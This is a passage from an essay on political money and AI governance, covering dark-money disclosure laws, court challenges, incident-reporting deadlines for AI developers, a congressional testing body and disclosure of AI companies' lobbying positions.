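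Dark money requires a different kind of disclosure, one that identifies the original donor. Arizona's voters approved a law in 2022 that makes large campaign spenders trace donations over $5,000 to their original source. The law would have revealed Larkfield as the source of its gift to Neighbours for Safe Workshops. Ridout, Franz and Fowler's *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) found in experiments that adverts by unknown groups persuaded people more than a candidate's own adverts, and that naming the donors reduced this advantage.

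These laws face growing legal resistance. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' main donors, partly because donors to unpopular causes may face harassment. *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan 'money out of politics' law* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of Michigan's voters approved a campaign finance law with new disclosure rules in November 2026. A month later a federal judge temporarily blocked its rules on "issue ads", according to Schuster's article of the same title (2026). The risk of harassment is a strong reason not to name a member who gives $50 to a small campaign group but a weak reason not to name a company that gives $2 million, so requiring disclosure only above a high threshold would answer much of the objection.

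### Measures aimed at AI developers

AI developers have private knowledge of their own models, which gives them influence even if they spend nothing on politics. General reforms would not remove this advantage, but legislators could reduce it by requiring developers to report serious incidents and by employing people who can understand the reports.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, and the company told Australia on 10 September. Under a 72-hour rule that covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier. A 15-day deadline would have required the report about two weeks earlier. To get a case like this reported, the rule would also have to cover internal models and break-ins that injure nobody, and require companies to search their own records.

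Such rules fit American law fairly well, since courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts. Rules that make a developer describe its opinions are legally riskier. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might use that decision to challenge a duty to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk. Companies also argue that detailed reports could help hackers and competitors. A confidential report to a regulator, with a shorter public version, would address most of this concern, but the public would then have to rely on the regulator's judgement.

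Reports are of limited use to legislators who cannot interpret them. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and tests some models before release. A similar body working for Congress could check companies' claims that a rule is unworkable. It would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and some of its experts would come from those companies or hope to join them. It would also need a legal right of access to models, because developers that grant access voluntarily can withdraw it when they dislike the results.

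Congress could also require the largest AI developers to publish every written position on AI rules they send to officials. Journalists had to use freedom of information rules to learn that OpenAI had asked the European Commission for lighter treatment. With this requirement, anyone could have compared that request with Sam Altman's speeches. Companies could respond by making their case in person or through a trade association, so the rule would also need to cover meeting summaries and the papers that associations submit for their members. There is little reason to limit the rule to AI, except that a rule for a few companies would be easier to pass and test.

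AI developers could adopt some limits without waiting for Congress. They could publish their lobbying positions, refuse to fund groups that hide their donors, and ask executives not to give to super PACs that campaign on AI. The last limit matters most, because a company's own restraint has little effect if its president can give $25 million. But a company cannot easily control its executives' private giving, and some state laws protect employees' political activity.

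The public could only partly verify a pledge to stop political spending once rivals do. If Anthropic promised to stop on condition that OpenAI's leaders, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz's founders did too, the public could check super PAC filings for spending by any of them, but could not check gifts to nonprofits unless the donors disclosed them. An agreement among competitors not to lobby could also raise antitrust questions, and it would leave out Musk unless he chose to join.
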